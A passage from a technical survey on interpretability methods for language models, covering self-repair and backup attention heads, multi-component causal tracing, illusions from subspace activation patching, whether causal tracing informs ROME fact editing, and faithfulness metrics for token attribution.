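Researchers found backup components years before they had this decomposition. In 2022, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads and, to their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their path patching with those heads knocked out and found other heads writing the name. They called the eight strongest Backup Name Mover Heads. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing parts.

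Later layers can compensate for a removed layer even in a model trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied such a model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They measured how much each layer's output contributed directly to the predicted token's logit, and how much that logit fell when they replaced the output. The fall was usually smaller than the direct contribution, although it should usually be at least as large because damage can spread to later layers. In their examples, replacing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, while late MLP blocks that had been lowering the predicted token's logit lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution.

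In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same thing for single heads on ordinary training text, across several model families. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers it by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

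Normalization alone may have accounted for 30% of the repair. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model divides everything that remains by a smaller number. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the remaining terms grow by 2%. The logit then falls to $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the head. Small groups of neurons also contributed, because they normally erase part of the head's output and stop doing so once it is gone. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

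### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a backup component already has a role in the intact model, and that the word "repair" is misleading. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit difference and a later neuron always adds 1 minus half of the head's output. In the intact model, the neuron contributes −1, for a total of 3. Without the head, the neuron contributes +1 and the total is 1. The total falls by 2 instead of 4, so the neuron seems to have compensated for the missing head, but it followed the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

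Deleting a component gives only two points on this curve, so it can't show whether the response is gradual or abrupt. They therefore had four models judge whether statements were true, and changed the main component in steps from its value on a true statement to its value on a matching false one. Of 81 later components that the change could reach, 68 responded with a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads they could test fit a line, and all seven were counterweights.

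This is good evidence that at least some self-repair needs no switch. However, the 81 components were found by searching for ones that write words about truth and falsity, and the main experiment covers only one task. Counterweights can't fully explain the IOI results. In the example with the head and the neuron, noising and denoising both give an effect of 2, so the interaction is zero. Explaining the gap of 2.281 for L9H9 requires something nonlinear, or a counterweight whose slope differs between the two prompts.

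*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that removing retrieval heads triggers more than one process. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads, the backup heads did not contribute more, as they should have if they compensate by responding directly to the loss of the retrieval heads' output.

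### Searching for groups

The oldest response to backup components is to knock out several components at once. Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness test, in which a circuit and the full model should still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit passed for random sets of heads and for whole classes, such as all the Name Mover Heads. But a greedy search found sets for which the two differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was missing something that showed up only when certain combinations of heads were removed.

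*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a chosen group of neurons, which is feasible only for small groups. The results of group tests still depend on the replacement values. The paper reached completely different conclusions about the same neurons when it replaced them with zeros than when it used values from other inputs.

Combining noising and denoising takes less computation. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits of the same size found by both. Removing the combined circuits did more damage, and searches with different random seeds agreed more closely. This makes sense for OR gates, since noising either input alone reveals neither, so a search has to pick one more or less by chance.

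Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups directly. They remove a known set of main components and score every other component by how much its own effect grows:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{size of } u\text{'s effect without the main set} - \text{size of } u\text{'s effect with it}$$

In the small network, with $x_1$ as the main set, $x_2$ has an effect of 0 when $x_1$ is present and 1 when it is removed. An irrelevant third input would have an effect of 0 both times. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish an input like $x_2$ from an irrelevant one. Their comparison of a candidate's effects with and without the main set captures interactions of every order between the candidate and that set, and takes only two runs per candidate.

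On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score computed from the intact model and 50% for chance. The top-ranked heads also helped compensate for the removed ones. Removing the Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, but also holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs lowered it by a further 0.90. The method found the backups only when it removed the right main set, which the user has to supply. Across other mechanisms, its scores correlated only weakly with measured repair, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

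Some circuits seem to lack a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that distinguishes living things from objects in each of four models, then searched for another in what remained. The best circuits it found recovered almost none of the behavior, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

### Multi-component causal tracing

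Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, ask a more general question. Out of $N$ components, which set of at most $S$ has the largest joint effect? Trying every set is hopeless, so they give each component a dial $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and blend its two activations:

$$\bar{h}_i = (1-m_i)\,f_i(\bar{g}_i) + m_i\,h'_i$$

Here $f_i(\bar{g}_i)$ is what the component would compute in the current run and $h'_i$ is its value from the changed prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts all the dials at once to minimize

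$$\frac{1}{1+\text{effect}} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

The first term rewards a large joint effect, the second penalizes using many components, and the third pushes each dial toward 0 or 1. The penalties grow during the search, which stops when at most $S$ dials are above 0.5.

Yan and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. Top-k measures each component alone and takes the highest-ranked ones. Greedy search adds one component at a time, always choosing the one that helps most given those already selected. One test changes a pronoun in sentences about people's jobs and measures the relative change in the model's preference for completions that go against gender stereotypes. These are results for attention heads:

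| Model | Method | Effect, 10% of heads | Effect, 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Top-k | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | Gradient search | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | Top-k | 0.155 | 0.188 | 29.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Gradient search | 0.159 | 0.212 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Top-k | 0.450 | 0.366 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gradient search | 0.366 | 2.449 | 1.9 |

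On GPT-2 medium, the gradient search came close to greedy search and was 229 times faster. The gain over top-k was modest, perhaps because changing one pronoun keeps the interactions small. On Llama, adding more of the individually best heads made the joint effect smaller, which can't happen if positive effects simply add up. Top-k still found a better set there with 10% of the heads, so the gradient search can miss sets that a simpler method finds.

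The set with the largest joint effect may not be the one that explains the output. In the small network, a search for the largest drop would select $h_1$ alone, because corrupting it lowers the output by 2, while changing both inputs lowers it by only 1. The search also doesn't determine how to divide credit within the set. When Yan and colleagues searched over attention heads and single MLP neurons together, the search selected almost only neurons, so they had to treat each layer's neurons as one component.

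### Reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prefer to treat interactions as findings rather than remove them from the scores. Only a search over combinations would be guaranteed to control for interactions, and that is infeasible in a large model. Ranking by the denoising effect just misses a different set of heads. Epidemiologists also treat interactions as findings. In one study of a stomach infection, drinking alcohol appeared to cause the infection in younger people but prevent it in older ones. Averaging over both groups would have hidden this difference, which was the most useful result.

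I think this is the right advice, and it isn't expensive.

Every component uses the same clean and corrupted runs, so measuring both effects takes two patched runs per component instead of one. A single number is enough unless the two effects differ. For example, if a prompt states a fact twice, the two numbers together show that either statement is sufficient, which neither number shows alone.

The interaction is harder to interpret mechanistically. On the IOI task, its sign and size mostly match the heads' roles, but researchers already knew those roles from years of work on the circuit. In a model whose functions are spread over many components, one head's interaction would mix its relationships with all the others, and separating them would still require group knockouts.

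## Artificial activations and what a located site proves

A patch that changes the output does not by itself show that the network normally uses the patched part in the same way. Nor does it show that the site with the largest effect is where the network stores the information, or the best place to change it.

### Activations that no input produces

A patch combines values from two runs, and the network may never compute that combination on its own. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason to expect this. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1, and two of them lie at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ relative to its center. Copying the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. Patching enough pairs will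 eventually produce such a point unless the activations fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. The researchers also tested three popular intervention methods on trained models, and all three produced activations measurably different from the natural ones.

Such a difference is harmless for most claims about the output if the later layers don't respond to it. But it can also activate a neuron that stays silent on every real input. Grant and colleagues show this with a small network that reads an activation $(a,b,c,d)$ and predicts class A if the sum of three neurons is positive:

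$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5), \quad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(b - 0.5), \quad n_3 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-c-d)$$

The patch takes activations from class B and adds the average difference between the two classes, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

| Activation | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, natural: $(1,0,1,0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, natural: $(0,1,1,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
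| Class B, natural: $(0,0,1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, natural: $(0,0,1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, patched: $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, patched: $(0.5,0.5,1,0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch switches both activations to class A, as intended, but it switches one of them only through $n_3$, which is zero for every natural activation. The experiment shows that adding this vector is enough to change the prediction, but not how the network normally recognizes class A. To claim that, a researcher would at least have to check that the patch activates the same neurons as real inputs from class A.

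This kind of patch can also behave differently in another context. Grant and colleagues added a context value that favors a third class, C. The patched activation still gave class A when this value was low, but it switched to C at a value too low to cause the switch in a natural run. Because no one can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the patched activations depart from natural ones and repeating the patch in varied contexts.

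They also tried to reduce the departure by penalizing patched activations that were far from the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. This reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway.

### A dormant pathway in three dimensions

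Many interpretability researchers think that models represent properties as directions in activation space rather than as single neurons. They therefore patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ along $v$ gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + \big(v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B\big)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network with one input, three hidden neurons and one output:

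$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 = x$$

The network copies its input to its output through $h_3$. The neuron $h_1$ also holds the input but is disconnected from the output, because its weight is 0. The neuron $h_2$ is dormant. It could affect the output, but it is 0 for every input.

Now patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$:

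1. The original activation is $(1,0,1)$, and the activation to patch from is $(5,0,5)$.
2. Their components along $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $5/\sqrt2$, a difference of $4/\sqrt2$.
3. Adding $4/\sqrt2$ times $v$ means adding $(2,2,0)$, so the patched activation is $(3,2,1)$.
4. The output is $2\times2 + 1 = 5$.

The output is what it would be if the input were 5, although $h_3$, the only neuron that normally carries the input to the output, still holds 1. The difference in $h_1$ has raised $h_2$ to 2, a value it never takes on real inputs. Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full would give $(5,0,1)$ and leave the output at 1. So patching along one direction of a plane can change the output even when patching the whole plane does not.

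### The test on GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect on the IOI task. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store" and "Then, John and Mary went to the store". To find the direction that encodes this order, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended.

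They searched in the MLP block of layer 8, which sits between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads and seemed to contribute little to the circuit. This block has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 entries, so at least three quarters of its activation space is disconnected from the output. This let them split the learned direction into a disconnected part and a part that affects the block's output. For comparison, they also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. There, they counted part of the direction as connected only if the Name Mover Heads' queries respond to it.

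The table gives the average reduction in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of 100% means the preference for the right name disappeared, and a negative number means it grew.

| What the patch replaced | Reduction | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
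| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP block, patching one direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole activation slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect, as in the three-neuron network. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, although a random block can't have learned to carry the order of the names.

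The residual-stream result held up much better. Removing the disconnected part made little difference, and the learned direction closely matched the one to which the Name Mover Heads' attention is most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). Also, no skip connection bypasses the residual stream at the last position, so a patch there can't add a second path alongside the normal one.

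These experiments support the claim that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the order of the names. For the MLP block, they support only the claim that pushing its activation in a certain direction can change GPT-2's preference.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the inventors of DAS, objected to the word "illusion". They regard these effects as discoveries about how networks represent information. They point out that natural activations usually vary in disconnected directions too, so a faithful direction can easily have a disconnected part.

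Their best argument uses the three-neuron network. Even the direction of $h_3$, which carries the signal, has a disconnected part. Removing this part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and the patch from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore rejects the one neuron that everyone agrees is right. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the right direction scores worse. If the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the output is 5 for both directions. Either way, the test can't identify the misleading direction in this network.

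Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in their small example are somewhat artificial, because rotating the three coordinates gives an equivalent network in which the misleading direction plays the role of $h_3$. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix two separate parts of the model, the MLP block and the residual stream. The problem with the test also doesn't affect the comparison with the whole MLP activation.

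In GPT-2, the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also warn that a large percentage reduction in the logit difference can mean very little. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model still gives the same answer. That example assumes the model is nearly undecided. In this experiment the average logit difference was about 3.5, so removing half of it is a considerable change. Makelov and colleagues argue that circuits often have several components sending the same signal, and three components with such an effect would be enough to switch the answer.

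Wu and colleagues' criticism is stronger for a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained one direction for each pair of facts, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction trained on a single pair can produce the desired answer without representing anything general about locations. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later became a co-author of that version. Overfitting is a less likely explanation for the IOI result, because the test prompts used different names, objects and sentence templates from the training prompts.

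The two sides mostly agree about what the patch does. They disagree about whether a pathway that the model could use but normally doesn't counts as part of an explanation. Such a pathway can explain what the model can do under intervention, but explaining why GPT-2 answered "Mary" to an ordinary prompt requires a pathway that was active on that prompt.

### Directions with a larger effect than the whole activation

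*Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) studies more generally why a learned direction often changes the output more than the whole activation does. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way.

Suppose a new input moves an activation from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole activation raises the output by 1. Copying only the part along a direction 22.5° from the first axis raises it by 1.207, because this patch also moves the activation along the second axis, which the new input leaves at 0. Copying the part along the perpendicular direction lowers the output by 0.207. The larger effect comes partly from a movement that the input never causes, so it doesn't show that the tilted direction isolates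 the relevant information better.

The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so DAS tends to find tilted directions. In the paper's tests on six small language models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-activation patches at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. In one movie review, patching the whole activation at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of changing the whole input, while patching only the learned direction there produced 86%. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-activation patches had no significant positive effect, even when combined with another region of the same layer. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total.

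The training objective seems to cause most of the excess. When the researchers trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation instead, its effects were close to that target. They also froze the attention weights after the patched site, which removed 58% of the summed excess. Much of the excess therefore comes from changing where later heads attend, in ways that the whole activation doesn't.

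The paper recommends reporting the whole-activation effect next to every learned effect. This takes only a few extra runs and would have exposed the problem in the MLP block immediately. But the comparison can't detect the misleading direction in the three-neuron network, because that direction has exactly the same effect as the whole hidden layer. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%), yet other evidence still suggests that it is faithful. An excess shows that part of the measured effect came from the method, but the direction may still represent the right information.

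### Tracing a fact and editing it

Causal tracing also influenced where researchers edit models. Meng and colleagues found large average effects in middle-layer MLPs, then developed ROME, an editing method that changes the output matrix of one such MLP. The edited MLP outputs a new vector for a subject, chosen so that the model gives a new answer. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that the traced layers store the facts.

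In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP outputs, five neighboring layers at a time, and recorded how much of the lost probability this restored. Separately, they used ROME to replace the fact with a false one at each of nine layers, and measured success by how much the false answer's probability rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with larger tracing effects there.

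Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME and similar methods could still change the many facts whose largest tracing effects were at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range these methods usually edit.

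One reason for caution about the correlation is that almost every edit succeeded. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing, or anything else, to predict. But the high scores are also evidence against using a successful edit to confirm a location, since the edit would probably have succeeded elsewhere too.

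Hase and colleagues then looked for a kind of edit whose success tracing does predict. They tried four variants: Tracing Reversal, Fact Erasure, Fact Amplification and Fact Forcing. Fact Forcing resembles causal tracing most closely, because it edits the model to give the right answer even when the subject is noisy. Only its success was clearly related to tracing effects. Even then, tracing effects explained only a small part of the variance, and always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

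The three-neuron network helps explain how an edit can work at a site the network doesn't use. Patching $h_1$ has no effect, because its output weight is 0. But changing that weight to 1 makes the output $2x$, because $h_1$ already held the input and the edit connected it to the output.

Makelov and colleagues argue that ROME can work in a similar way. An MLP block's activations may contain information about the subject that the block's output matrix normally discards, and ROME changes that matrix. They built a patch along a single direction, and this patch often closely approximated a ROME edit. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every success score fell below 0.001. This suggests that an edit can succeed in many layers between the subject and the answer, whether or not the model recalls the fact there. The evidence is indirect because they removed the disconnected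 part from the approximation rather than from ROME itself.

Tracing can still help with editing. Meng and colleagues used the average trace to find a region where edits work well, and researchers still combine tracing with editing, as in *PRISM Edit* and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, both from 2026. But to show that tracing helped, a study has to compare edits at the traced site with the same edits at a fixed default layer. A trace alone shows only that restoring a particular activation recovers the answer after a particular corruption.

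### A large effect where little information is readable

A large effect doesn't show that a site holds the final answer, either. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image transformer to count squares and rectangles. They patched activations between pictures with different numbers of objects, and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the count from an activation.

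In one experiment, the same square appeared in a picture with one object and a picture with two. Patching the square's activation from the second picture into the first at a middle layer changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although probes decoded the count poorly from the object positions at those layers. In the last layers, probes were over 90% accurate at the same positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer. Probes could also decode the count by the middle layers from the position where the model produces its answer, but patching that position changed the answer only in the last layers.

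Perhaps the middle-layer activations carry an intermediate result that attention later combines into a count. In pictures with more objects, patches there often moved the answer toward the right number without reaching it, which fits this explanation. But a weak linear probe can't rule out that the count is present in a more complicated form, and the study covers only one model and 20 pairs of pictures. The patches show that the model uses something at those positions to produce its answer, but identifying it requires further evidence, such as patches between pictures that have the same count but differ in other ways.

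### Averages that mix recall with guessing

Even if a site has a large effect on average, it may have that effect on only some of the prompts. A model can complete a factual prompt correctly by chance, without having stored the fact, as GPT-2 XL seemed to do on a prompt about Madame de Montesson. Keeping only the prompts that a model completes correctly doesn't remove these cases.

Suppose a model recalls the answer in 60 of 100 prompts and guesses it from the sound of a name in the other 40. Restoring a middle-layer activation recovers 20 percentage points when the model recalls and 2 when it guesses. Restoring a different activation recovers 1 point when it recalls and 5 when it guesses. The averages are 12.8 and 2.6 points, mostly because of the large effect in the recall prompts, so the map would show the middle-layer site as more important even though the other site matters more when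 the model guesses.

An average like this supports a claim about the whole set of prompts. Before claiming that a site recalls facts, researchers would have to separate the prompts the model answers by recall from those it answers by guessing. One way is to replace the person with an invented one who has a similar name. If the model still gives the same place, it may well have been guessing about the real person too, and the original prompt belongs in a separate average.

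## Testing token scores against changed inputs

Researchers can test a token score by changing the input text and running the model again. Sometimes they change one token at a time, as in RIFT's replacement test and the comparison of relevance with leave-one-out. More often they use the scores to choose a group of tokens and change them together.

### Deleting tokens and keeping tokens

Two standard measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language tasks in which people marked the evidence for each answer. Let $R$ be the highest-scored tokens, often the top 10%, and let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text $x$:

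$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(\text{only } R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting $R$, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything except $R$, so lower is better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is 70% confident that a movie review is positive. Without the highlighted words, its confidence falls to 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave 65%, sufficiency would be 0.05.

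A deletion curve, the basis of the RISE scores, shows the output's probability as the test removes tokens from the highest-scored to the lowest, so a lower curve is better. An insertion curve shows that probability as the test restores the tokens in the same order, so a higher curve is better.

These tests can favor different methods. Suppose a review consists of the words "great, never boring", and a model gives these invented probabilities of a positive review:

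| Words the model sees | Probability |
|---|---|
| great, never, boring | 0.9 |
| never, boring | 0.8 |
| great, boring | 0.5 |
| great, never | 0.8 |
| great | 0.8 |
| never | 0.4 |
| boring | 0.1 |
| (none) | 0.5 |

Method A ranks the words "great", "never", "boring". Method B ranks them "never", "great", "boring".

| Test | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of the top word | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |
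| Sufficiency of the top word | 0.1 | 0.5 | A |
| Average height of the deletion curve | 0.575 | 0.5 | B |
| Average height of the insertion curve | 0.75 | 0.65 | A |

Both rankings are valid. "Great" alone is nearly enough for a positive prediction, while removing "never" from the full review changes the prediction most. Denoising and noising differ in the same way. In the small network with two sufficient inputs, $x_1$ has a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which would normally count as a failure.

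A deletion curve can also rise. In the example, removing "boring" last raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5. Yuan and colleagues replace each point on their deletion curves with the lowest value so far, so later rises don't count.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure called infidelity. Infidelity uses the scores $\phi$ to predict how much the output will fall after a change $I$ to the input, and averages the squared error:

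$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Infidelity can rank the same two sets of scores in opposite orders, depending on which inputs the test removes. In the small network at $(1,1)$, removing one input at a time leaves the output unchanged, so scores of $(0,0)$ have an infidelity of 0 and scores of $(0.5,0.5)$ have 0.25. If the test removes both inputs together, the output falls by 1, and the infidelity is 1 for $(0,0)$ and 0 for $(0.5,0.5)$.

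Shanklin and colleagues conclude that choosing a test is not a neutral technical decision, because someone has to justify which changes to try, what result counts in favor of an explanation and how to combine the results. They apply this to American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. If two tests give different answers about which reasons are accurate, the choice of test affects what lenders tell applicants.

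### Text that nobody would write

Deleting words often leaves text unlike anything the model normally reads, a problem that *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises for the sufficiency test. The output's probability may then fall because the text is odd rather than because important evidence is missing.

Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognize whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words or lacked them, and wrapped it around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper returned the classifier's own answer on complete texts. It gave the predicted class a probability of 0 when the highlighted words were missing and 1 when only those words were present.

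Adding the wrapper raised comprehensiveness on movie reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 when attention weights were the explanation. The classifier's accuracy on complete reviews didn't change, and neither did the explanations. With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than the best score without it, 0.38.

The experiment shows that published scores depend on how a model responds to fragments it may never receive in use. It doesn't show that the scores are inflated, because ordinary models contain no such detector. Retraining the model on incomplete text would expose it to these fragments, but Hsia and colleagues point out that the retrained model would no longer be the one that needed explaining.

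### Scoring well by keeping more words

A fair comparison must also remove the same amount of text for every method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single tokens with ones made of interacting tokens or spans, and adjusts its thresholds so that each kind removes the same number of tokens.

This is less straightforward for "soft" tests, which use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. These tests treat each score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 as a probability. Soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) keeps each token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) does the reverse, removing each embedding with probability $s_i$. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the model's next-word distributions before and after the change, and $\Delta_0$ is that distance when every embedding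 is zero, then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

A higher result is better on both tests. But if a method gave every token a score of 1, one test would keep the whole text and the other would remove all of it. The method would get a result of 1 on both, even though its scores don't distinguish the tokens that matter from those that don't.

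In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$. For example, with scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, the test keeps an average of 1.16 of four tokens. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ changes the scores to 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which raises the average to 1.8 tokens without changing their ranking. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

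These are some of the researchers' results for Llama 3.1 8B on movie reviews. Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines attention with gradients.

| Method | Words kept before control | Soft-NS before | Soft-NS after | Soft-NC before | Soft-NC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 | 0.013 | 0.437 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 | 0.005 | 0.412 |
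| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 | 0.005 | 0.410 |
| Gradient size | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 | 0.006 | 0.399 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 | 0.004 | 0.433 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.420 |

The values before and after control are on different scales, so only the rankings can be compared. Before control, random scores ranked second on sufficiency, evidently because they kept the most words. After control, they ranked last, while attention scores rose from second-to-last to first.

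The comparison still leaves doubts about the methods. Random scores beat integrated gradients and gradient size on comprehensiveness even with the control applied. On sufficiency, no method had the highest average over five datasets on both Llama and Mistral. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but Huang and Chan chose its number of layers for each dataset and model based on its results on these same measures, which gives it an advantage.

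The test was also run with attention held at its original weights. This version suits methods that treat attention as fixed, but it can't measure the full effect of editing a prompt.

New methods are still evaluated with scores that don't control for how many words are kept or removed. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines attention rollout, second derivatives and the effect of masking. Second derivatives can reveal tokens that matter even when their gradient is zero. But the paper measures faithfulness with the original Soft-NC and Soft-NS, so part of HETA's reported lead could come from keeping or removing more words.

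### Replacing words with plausible alternatives

Replacing words instead of deleting them keeps the text closer to normal. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and has a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps. If the prediction doesn't change, the test masks more tokens. The best attribution method is the one that lets the editor change the prediction with the fewest replacements.

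The result depends on the editor as well as the scores. If a method highlights an unimportant word, the editor might still change the prediction by replacing that word with "not". This would show that the position is a good place to add new evidence, but not that the original word was responsible for the prediction.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids choosing a single replacement. In the log ratio that serves as its score, the denominator is the average probability of the response $r$ over every token $p'$ that could stand at position $\mu$:

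$$P(r \mid p \text{ without } p_\mu) = \sum_{p'} P(r \mid \text{prompt with } p')\; P(p' \mid \text{rest of the prompt})$$

A left-to-right model doesn't directly provide the second factor, because the rest of the prompt includes later words. The method computes it with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of $p'$ given the earlier words by the probability of the later words given $p'$, then normalizing.

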